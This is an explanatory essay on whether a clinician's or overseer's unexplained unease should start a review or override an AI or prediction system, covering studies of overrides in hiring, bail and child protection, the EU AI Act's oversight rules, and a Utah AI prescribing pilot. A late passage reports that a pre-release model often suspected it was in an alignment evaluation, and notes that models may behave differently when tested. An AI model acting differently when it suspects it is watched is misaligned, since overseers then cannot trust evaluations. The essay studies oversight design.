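The hold is the best choice only when the harm is imminent and irreversible. If there is time for the review to stop the action, going ahead is better because it avoids 960 unnecessary delays. Even when the harm is imminent, these error rates make the hold better than going ahead only if the harm is more than 40 times as bad as the delay. A patient's collapse at home would often be that much worse than a few extra hours on a ward.

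*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the treatment threshold depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which doctors made choices about hypothetical hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. From those choices, the researchers calculated that a stable patient should be treated without a test only if the probability of tuberculosis was above 97%, while the threshold for an unstable patient was 23%. If a doctor feels uneasy about an unstable patient's diagnosis, holding back the drugs until a test result arrives could be the most harmful option. Starting treatment and testing at the same time may be safer, as long as the doctor can stop the drugs later.

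Temporary measures can also be a heavy burden. For *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked a class of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, about isolating someone who might have COVID-19 early in the pandemic. The students divided 100 points between the harms of isolating a healthy person and those of failing to isolate an infected one. On average, they gave 43 points to unnecessary isolation, which implies that they would isolate someone only if the chance of infection was at least 43%. An unexplained feeling that is right one time in ten is far below that threshold. The scenario also included no reliable test that could have ended the isolation early.

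A hold therefore has to be short, and someone must be available to review it. If a ward doctor delays a discharge on Friday evening and no senior colleague comes until Monday, the patient spends the weekend in hospital because of one person's unease. The ward should decide in advance how long a hold can last, who will review it, and whether the patient goes home if the reviewer doesn't come.

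## Studies of people who may overrule a prediction system

In the arrangements described so far, a doctor's or nurse's alarm starts a test or a pause, and somebody else can still find that the alarm was mistaken. People who work with prediction systems often have more power. They can *override* the system, replacing its recommendation with their own decision, and often nobody checks whether they were right. Researchers have studied overrides in hiring, bail and child protection. In hiring and bail, people who overrode the system mostly made the decisions worse.

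### The broken leg

The classic argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would overrule the formula, because it takes no account of the broken leg, which almost rules out the trip.

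This supports overruling a formula only under fairly strict conditions. A broken leg is a definite fact that other people can check. It makes a trip to the cinema very unlikely, and it is too rare for the people who built the formula to have allowed for it. A friend's vague sense that the professor would rather stay in is a much weaker reason. An unexplained alarm is harder to classify, because a GP may be reacting to something as informative as a broken leg, such as a change in a patient's colour, or to nothing that matters. The feeling could be the same in both cases.

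Meehl mostly favoured formulas. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared them with clinicians' judgement, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. He and later colleagues argued that people see too many "broken legs", or unusual facts that seem to justify overruling a formula. Almost every case has something unusual about it, and the person who notices it can't easily tell whether it matters. People also seldom find out that they were wrong to make an exception. For example, a manager who overrules a formula to reject an applicant never sees how well that applicant would have done.

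Even a fairly perceptive person can make a formula's predictions less accurate by overruling it too often. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 90 right. An observer reverses 20 of them, including six of the ten that were wrong. That is far better than chance, but the other 14 reversals spoil correct predictions, so the total falls from 90 right to 82. The observer improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversals are correct.

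### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In the field studies of hiring and bail, the records show when a manager or judge overrode a recommendation but usually not why. The studies therefore count an override the same way whether it came from a hunch, a prejudice or a well-documented reason, so their results apply only indirectly to unexplained alarm.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker stayed only 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers stayed about 25% longer after the test was introduced, so it evidently contained useful information.

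The researchers then looked at 445 managers who made 91,000 hires with the test available. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions that their pool of applicants allowed. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

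Hoffman and colleagues had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that the managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

One weakness of the study is that its records don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. The study also compares managers rather than individual decisions, so some of the exceptions may well have been good ones.

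### Judges who overruled a risk score

In the US, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to the NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

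A judge may overrule the score even if she doesn't think it is wrong, because she is willing to accept more risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge released 70%, they compared her with an algorithm that released the 70% it rated safest.

Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. This let the researchers estimate the missing outcomes from the results of judges who released more people.

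On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random, and 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, so at least some people know when to overrule it.

The better judges used the information in the algorithm in much the same way as the others, but differed in how they used information that only the judges had. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement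 in results. Similarly, a GP who has just missed a cancer might feel alarmed about the next few patients.

A court could in principle let only the better judges overrule the algorithm. But it would first have to measure every judge's results, because the better judges had about as much experience as the others. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that difference is not enough to select them by.

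Doctors who depart from guidelines have a mixed record too. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in which most departures had no measurable justification and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. They also cite another study in which physicians and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

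### Surgeons against a risk calculator

Surgeons can see things that are missing from a risk calculator's data. In *Does trusting your doctor's gut feeling lead to better care?* (Colino, 2024), the trauma surgeon Gabriel Brat says that surgeons should look at the patient first, because the recorded data may not match what they see. Mohammad Ghassemi, who studies medical decision-making, mentions posture, facial expressions and the way patients answer questions. According to a photo caption in the same article, surgeons' intuition outperformed predictive models in a 2023 study.

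*Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition* (Marwaha, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared surgeons' intuition at a Boston hospital with a standard calculator of surgical risk. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician’s Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) describes the method. Just before an operation, the surgeon received a text message asking whether the patient's risk of complications was lower than average, average or higher. The researchers built one model from the answers for 216 patients and another from clinical data on 9,182 patients.

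| Model | Accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---:|
| Surgeon's intuition | 0.70 |
| Risk calculator | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.83 |

The surgeons' intuition predicted complications, but adding it to the calculator did not measurably improve the predictions. According to Brat, this is because surgeons take in a lot of information that the calculator lacks but have no consistent way to weigh it.

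The comparison was a little unfair to the surgeons. They had only three answers to choose from, while a calculator can distinguish a 4% risk from a 9% one. They may also have already refused to operate on some of the patients who looked worst, which would leave them less to detect by intuition among the rest. Most of them were trauma and emergency surgeons, who often have little time to get to know a patient. Senior surgeons were more accurate than trainees.

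Nurses did better in the Dutch study of surgical wards, where their worry improved on the predictions of a vital-sign score alone. One likely reason is that they had hours to watch each patient and a checklist of specific changes, whereas the surgeons gave a single overall judgement before the operation. Whether human judgement adds to a formula probably depends largely on how much the person has observed that the formula leaves out.

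### Child-protection staff and the faulty scores

The best evidence that people's doubts can track a system's errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's earlier contact with public services. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report if its score for the risk of the child's removal from home was 18 or higher.

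The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for a dataset of 11,802 reports and compared them with what staff had done.

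Staff investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were somewhat more sceptical of the mistaken flags but still followed most of them.

Staff were much better at spotting danger that the tool had missed. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff were about as likely to investigate a report that should have been flagged whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

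When scores were too high, staff corrected them noticeably only in the top range. They were therefore better at adding cases the tool had missed than at clearing cases it had wrongly flagged. This resembles the results for GPs, whose alarm is a better reason to investigate further than their lack of alarm is to stop.

The staff probably had identifiable reasons for their doubts. They had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the family history that the tool had lost, so they could see what Meehl called the broken leg. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A newer worker who had always relied on the score, or one without access to the records, might have done much worse. It is also unclear from the study how many of the corrections began with a feeling that the worker couldn't explain.

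De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Staff therefore seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the system was broken. A worker who overrules a score protects one child, but the county learns nothing about the fault unless somebody asks why staff keep disagreeing with the scores.

### A randomised trial in child protection

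In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool with teams of social workers in another American county. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The team could ignore the score without a supervisor's permission. The trial covered 4,681 children.

Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more children with high scores. The teams seem to have become better at judging which high-scoring children needed a visit. Among uninvestigated children with the top score of 20, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it.

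This may have worked because the county deliberately limited the tool to past records and left the staff to assess the current allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the tool paid more attention to what had changed in a family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, including those with uncertainty recorded in the notes.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills estimated how well it could have done, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. They conclude that staff using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone. But the difference in harm to children was too small to distinguish from chance, so the trial gives stronger evidence for showing staff the score than for letting them make the final decision. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and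 low-income families, without a matching reduction in harm.

### When people don't use the power they have

Whether people overrule a system also depends on their willingness to disagree with it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One plausible reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation has some protection from blame if the defendant commits a crime.

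van Voorst (2025), in *Redefining intelligence*, observed doctors and nurses who worked with AI in four hospitals. A cardiologist whose screen marked high-risk patients in red, as people to call that morning, said this "doesn't necessarily mean I will". In another case, the staff who were formally responsible for overseeing a system trusted it so much, and understood it so little, that they contributed almost nothing to the outcome. Both groups had the right to disagree, so that right alone says little about how much checking takes place.

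Doctors may be least willing to accept AI advice about their sickest patients. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta in early 2025. While 75% said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient, only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one, and 79% thought that relying on AI too much could harm patients. These are opinions about imagined situations, so they don't show whether the clinicians would be right to reject the advice, but they do suggest that many vetoes would concern patients for whom a mistake could be fatal.

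### Why a veto costs more as systems improve

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Grimon and Mills think their social workers benefited because they knew what the tool lacked. But the pooled experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken doctors on some tasks.

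*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians had no patient to look at, so they lacked the kind of cue that often causes alarm, but seeing the patient would probably not close gaps this large.

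An invented example shows what such accuracy does to the value of a veto. Suppose a doctor feels uneasy about 60% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and 10% of its right ones, the same rates as for the GP in the first table. Whenever the doctor feels uneasy, the doctor's own diagnosis replaces the AI's. It is correct in 36% of the cases that the AI got wrong, and always incorrect when the AI was right. For 1,000 patients, the results depend on how accurate the AI is:

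| AI accuracy | Errors that cause unease | Right answers that cause unease | Errors the doctor corrects | Net change in right answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | 108 | +58 |
| 83% | 102 | 83 | 37 | −46 |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 11 | −84 |

The doctor's intuition is equally good in all three rows. The veto becomes harmful because a better AI makes fewer errors for the doctor to correct and gives more correct answers that the doctor might overrule. With these numbers, the veto stops helping once the AI is right about 68% of the time.

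The doctor might do better than this, since someone who notices an error may also know the right answer. If the doctor corrected every error that caused unease, the veto would add 19 right answers at 83% accuracy but still lose 65 at 95%. The doctor might also do worse, because the errors that remain in a very accurate system may be hard for people to notice.

If the AI were 95% accurate, 30 of the 125 uneasy feelings would concern a real error, so unease would still raise the chance that the AI was wrong from 5% to 24%. That is too low to justify replacing the AI's answer with the doctor's, but it could easily be high enough to justify another test, for much the same reasons as a GP's alarm.

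## Whether unease about an AI system should start a review or settle the matter

A doctor who feels uneasy about an AI system's diagnosis can either replace the diagnosis or ask somebody to review it. The best-known law on human oversight of AI deals mainly with replacing it.

### The right to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring and policing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use such a system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

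Article 14 doesn't require overseers to give a reason for an override, so a vague feeling would be enough. It also doesn't specify when they should override a system, or require anyone to check afterwards whether they were right.

The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so the match starts a review and people settle the matter. But EU or national law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the check would be disproportionate.

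None of these duties applies yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.

Doctors who have the right to override an AI system may rarely use it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, describes a specialist who performs a thyroid ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon argues that putting a clinician "in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who have neither the time nor the insight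 into these systems to catch their errors reliably.

AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research, calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output, but warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely makes mistakes.

In the thyroid case, the tool flagged a possible problem and the doctor felt reassured. If reassurance shouldn't settle the matter for GPs, it probably shouldn't here either. Short of a biopsy, a colleague could look at the same images, or the patient could come back for another scan.

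### A second doctor for disagreements

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a procedure of this kind, which they call the rule of disagreement. The doctor diagnoses the patient first, and then the AI system makes its own diagnosis. If the diagnoses agree, the doctor goes ahead. If they conflict, a second doctor has to give an opinion.

Kempt and Nagel's argument is mainly about responsibility. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide that they need more evidence. A doctor can't do this with an AI system that can't explain its answer or respond to the doctor's reasons. It would be irresponsible to ignore an accurate system, but also to adopt an answer that nobody can defend. They compare this to a case where a trusted colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the two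 doctors can discuss it. They think the first doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's view.

AI systems can now discuss a diagnosis at length, which weakens the part of the argument about exchanging reasons. But their explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers, and they still can't take responsibility for a mistake.

An invented example shows what the rule does to accuracy. Suppose 1,000 patients each need a yes-or-no diagnosis. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated:

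| First doctor | AI | Patients | Under the rule |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | Go ahead |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Second doctor |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Second doctor |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Go ahead |

The second doctor sees 260 patients. If this doctor is also right 80% of the time, independently of the others, 208 of the 260 get the right diagnosis. The total is then 928 correct diagnoses out of 1,000, compared with 900 for the AI alone.

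But nobody reviews the 20 cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake. An unexplained alarm could help catch some of these, because a doctor can agree with the AI's diagnosis, have no alternative to offer and still feel that something is wrong. Suppose the doctor has this feeling in 60% of the 20 shared mistakes and 10% of the 720 shared correct answers. Reviewing those cases too would add 84 reviews, 12 of which would involve a real mistake.

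The rule also depends on the doctor making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), their shorter account of the proposal, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor could read the AI's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest building systems that respond only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. This would also help doctors notice unease, since it may be harder to see that something doesn't fit after reading a confident answer.

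### Disagreement without a winner

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise this rule and the two simpler rules of always deferring to the AI and always overruling it. They object that all three treat the doctor and the AI as opponents, one of whom must be right. Both could be wrong, or each could be partly right because they have different evidence.

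Pozzi and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness, a history of bleeding in the gut and a small clot in the lungs. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor can see that the patient is stable and knows that the patient fears bleeding, so she prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. They suggest that the AI's advice might lead her to choose a short course of blood thinners instead.

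That may be a good compromise for this patient, but compromising isn't safe in general. If the AI had mistaken a flaw in the scan for a clot, even a short course of treatment would risk bleeding for no benefit. Some of their other suggestions are better suited to a doctor who feels uneasy without knowing why, because they don't require the doctor to know who is right. These include gathering more evidence, repeating the diagnostic process and suspending treatment until the diagnosis is clearer.

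Pozzi and colleagues also defend doctors' "trained 'gut feeling'" as valuable knowledge that is hard to quantify. They think supporters of deference to AI undervalue it, because even those who accept a gut feeling as an excuse for departing from an AI's recommendation still expect the doctor to justify doing so. Their defence is a reason to consider such feelings, but it doesn't establish how accurate they are.

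They don't think people should overrule AI whenever they disagree with it. As a warning, they cite the 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where staff overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. But those staff overruled an alarm to keep the ride going. A person who stops a ride because of a bad feeling will usually do much less harm.

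They raise two practical objections to second opinions. A clot may need treatment before another doctor is available, and the second doctor may propose a third treatment. The second objection is more serious than the first, which is weak in their own example because the doctor plans to watch the patient and so has time to phone a colleague.

They conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement between doctors and AI. This seems right for protocols that specify the answer, but it is less convincing for one that only specifies who reviews the case next, because the reviewer can still side with the doctor, the AI or neither.

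### Oversight as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary, and then watch what happens. Monitoring is a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong until they have enough evidence to act.

For this to work, the cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. When an alarm is unexplained, the overseer has probably noticed something but can't yet interpret it.

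One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist might feel that the tool has been "off" all week but be unable to point to a clear mistake. The cause could be a new scanner setting or just a run of unusual patients. The radiologist may have no way to find out, but someone with access to the tool's results across the whole hospital could.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, so that a person who checks individual outputs in real time can flag a case for people who study the system's overall behaviour, often over days or weeks. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case as an intervention, alongside correcting an output or halting a process.

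Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faults from normal behaviour from how much evidence they demand before they react. How much they should demand depends on the reaction, as with the thresholds for testing and treating patients. Suppose one output in 100 has a serious fault, and unease has a likelihood ratio of six, as in the first invented table about GPs. An output that causes unease then has odds of 6 to 99 of being faulty, or a probability of about 6%. If a review would find the fault, raising a flag is worthwhile as long as a missed fault is more than 16.5 times (99 ÷ 6) as bad as an unnecessary review, which will often be true.

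Shutting the system down for everyone would need a much higher chance of a fault than 6%. If an unnecessary shutdown did half as much harm as the fault, the chance would have to exceed one in three.

### How a gut-feeling criterion could work

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft prescriptions for patients going home, and a pharmacist checks them. The pharmacist feels uneasy about one draft, although the drug, dose and possible interactions all look fine. What should the hospital let the pharmacist do?

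The first step is to decide who may raise such a concern. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives powers to the people assigned to oversight, but they may never see the AI's output alongside the patient it concerns. Nurses, doctors, pharmacists and patients should all be able to raise a flag, and the listed reasons should include "unexplained concern". The hospital worry criterion suggests that staff find it easier to speak up when the rules explicitly list worry as a reason.

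The pharmacist should then write down which draft caused the concern, which version of the system produced it, a percentage estimate of how likely a serious fault is, and anything that might have prompted the feeling. "I don't know" has to be an acceptable answer to the last question. The system should automatically save the patient data it used and a log of what it did, because the same model may give a different answer an hour later. The form should take a minute at most. If raising a concern takes much more work than approving the draft, people will approve the draft, as in the thyroid case.

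The review needs information that the pharmacist didn't have. A reviewer who only rereads the draft will probably also conclude that it looks fine. A better reviewer might open the patient's full records, phone the ward, or rerun the system with one detail changed to see whether the answer shifts in a strange way. To avoid being swayed by the pharmacist's worry, the reviewer could first judge the draft in a small batch with others that had worried nobody. After writing down an opinion on each, the reviewer would learn which one the pharmacist had flagged, and the two could talk.

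Somebody should also look at all the flags together. Three vague concerns about the same drug in one week may point to a fault that no single case would reveal. Otherwise the hospital could repeat what happened in Allegheny County, where staff corrected individual scores without discovering that the tool was broken. The job should belong to one named person, because when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse if two people shared the oversight role.

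Most flags shouldn't stop the AI's work, for the reasons given earlier about temporary holds. The hospital can hold the flagged prescription for an hour while the AI continues to draft others. If the patient needs the drug urgently, a doctor can prescribe without the AI. A doctor should also take over if the hour passes without a review, so that the prescription is neither filled nor refused by default.

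A pause makes more sense if an AI agent is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting old patient records. Even then, stopping halfway could do more damage to the records than finishing, which is why the "safe state" in Article 14 matters.

Finally, the reviewer should tell the pharmacist within a week or so what the review found, and later whether the patient came to any harm. The hospital also needs to check a random sample of drafts that nobody flagged. Suppose it finds serious faults in 5 of 100 flagged drafts and in only 2 of 1,000 unflagged ones. The flagged drafts were then 25 times as likely to be faulty, so the flags are informative even if staff think 95 false alarms are too many. If it instead finds faults in 50 of the 1,000, the flags carry no information and the hospital should drop the criterion.

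### Can overseers develop a reliable intuition?

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both, while stock pickers usually don't. An expert's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

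GPs partly meet these conditions. The signs of serious illness change little over a career, and a full-time GP in England who sees eight new cancers a year will see about 240 in 30 years. GPs often learn what happened to their patients, though for cancer this can take months, and they may never hear about a patient who moved away. This patchy feedback could help explain why studies disagree about whether experience makes GPs' gut feelings more accurate.

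People who oversee AI are usually in a worse position than doctors. Suppose an overseer checks 50 outputs a day and one in 5,000 has a serious fault. They will see one about once every 20 working weeks, and may not recognise it. By then the developer may have replaced the model with one that makes different mistakes. Nobody may even know whether the rate is one in 5,000 or one in 500, because finding out would require thoroughly checking outputs that seemed fine.

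The cues can also mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A seriously ill patient often looks ill, but a false answer from a language model can read just as well as a true one. The absence of unease is therefore probably even less reassuring with AI than with patients.

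Mitchell and colleagues also describe how oversight skills fade. People who let AI do a task get less practice at it, and some researchers call the resulting decline "intuition rust". A person who learns the task with AI from the start may never develop the intuition. Experienced programmers have treated an AI agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

Even careful testing may mislead overseers about a system, because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

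The analogy with GPs works better for some kinds of unease than for others. An experienced pharmacist knows what normal prescriptions look like for many kinds of patients, and a new AI model doesn't change that, so a feeling that "this doesn't fit this patient" draws on the sort of experience Kahneman and Klein had in mind. The pharmacist has much less experience to draw on when the system itself seems to be behaving strangely, having known this version for perhaps a few months and rarely learned when it was wrong.

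Organisations could give overseers better feedback by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and telling overseers the same day which ones they caught. This would provide far more practice than waiting for real errors, although overseers might become good at spotting planted errors that don't resemble real ones.

If people's intuitions about an AI system are unreliable, that is a strong reason not to let their unease settle the matter, but a weaker reason not to let it start a review that takes little effort. A hospital has to measure how informative its pharmacists' unease about AI is, and shouldn't assume that it is as informative as a GP's alarm about a patient.

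### Tired reviewers, weak second opinions and slow reviews

Reviewers get tired, and a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates how sending them more cases can eventually let more dangerous actions through.

Overseers also cannot avoid this by checking everything themselves. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses, and to discuss the work with other overseers. Unexplained concerns could also help reviewers choose which cases to spend time on, as long as the hospital limits the total. When there are too many flags, reviewers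 could start with those where the possible harm is greatest and the person's percentage is highest.

A second doctor may also understand no more than the first. In the example with 1,000 patients, the second doctor has to be right in at least 69% of the disagreements (180 of 260) for the rule to do as well as the AI alone. If the second doctor is right in only half of them, the rule gets 850 patients right, 50 fewer than the AI alone. This could easily happen if both doctors had the same training and find the same patients difficult.

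It is best to choose a review for the new information it brings. A blood test or a call to the patient may add more than another doctor's opinion of the same scan. A different AI system could also do the first check, though it may repeat the original system's mistakes if the two learned from similar data. Kempt and Nagel would still want a doctor to take responsibility for the final decision, which the doctor could make after seeing the results of these checks.

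Putting an action on hold gives reviewers time if it can safely wait, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone feels uneasy about the first. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several AI agents work together. A review that comes too late for one case can still protect later ones if the reviewer has the authority to change or suspend the system. When harm is both fast and irreversible, a person's unease isn't an adequate safeguard, so the organisation has to restrict in advance what the system can do.

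Utah is trying a mixture of advance limits, holds and sampled checks. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

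1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

In the first stage, every prescription needs a physician's approval, so an uneasy physician can withhold it and ask the patient another question. In the second stage, the patient may already be using the treatment. In the third, physicians won't see most prescriptions, so patients and pharmacists may be the only people able to notice a problem. A gut-feeling criterion would therefore be most useful in the third stage, when the fewest professionals are checking prescriptions.

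The early stages also provide limited evidence about rare faults. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. These limits assume that the physicians would catch every error and that the company doesn't change the model in the meantime.

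Sampling can also miss problems for a while. If 1% of prescriptions have a serious fault and a physician checks a random 20 a week, the chance of checking at least one faulty prescription is only 18% in a given week, rising to 87% over ten weeks. Flags from patients and pharmacists could shorten the wait by pointing the physician to suspicious cases, but the random sample should continue because some faults won't worry anyone.

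Acne cream is a sensible place to start, since a mistake will usually do little harm and most patients can wait a day for a review. The same stages would be much riskier for drugs such as blood thinners. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company lasts 12 months and specifies that it is not a state endorsement of the company's use of AI.

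### The missing test

The case for a gut-feeling criterion in AI oversight rests on an analogy with medicine rather than a direct test. The accident in Allegheny County comes closest to a direct test, but the study of it couldn't separate doubts staff could explain from those they couldn't.

In a direct test, overseers would record any unease, and whether they could explain it, before they learned anything about the outcome. Researchers would then check flagged and unflagged outputs equally thoroughly. If one output in 1,000 had a serious fault, they would have to examine about 50,000 outputs to find 50 faults. Planting errors would let them run a far smaller study, which would at least show whether overseers feel uneasy about faults they can't yet describe.
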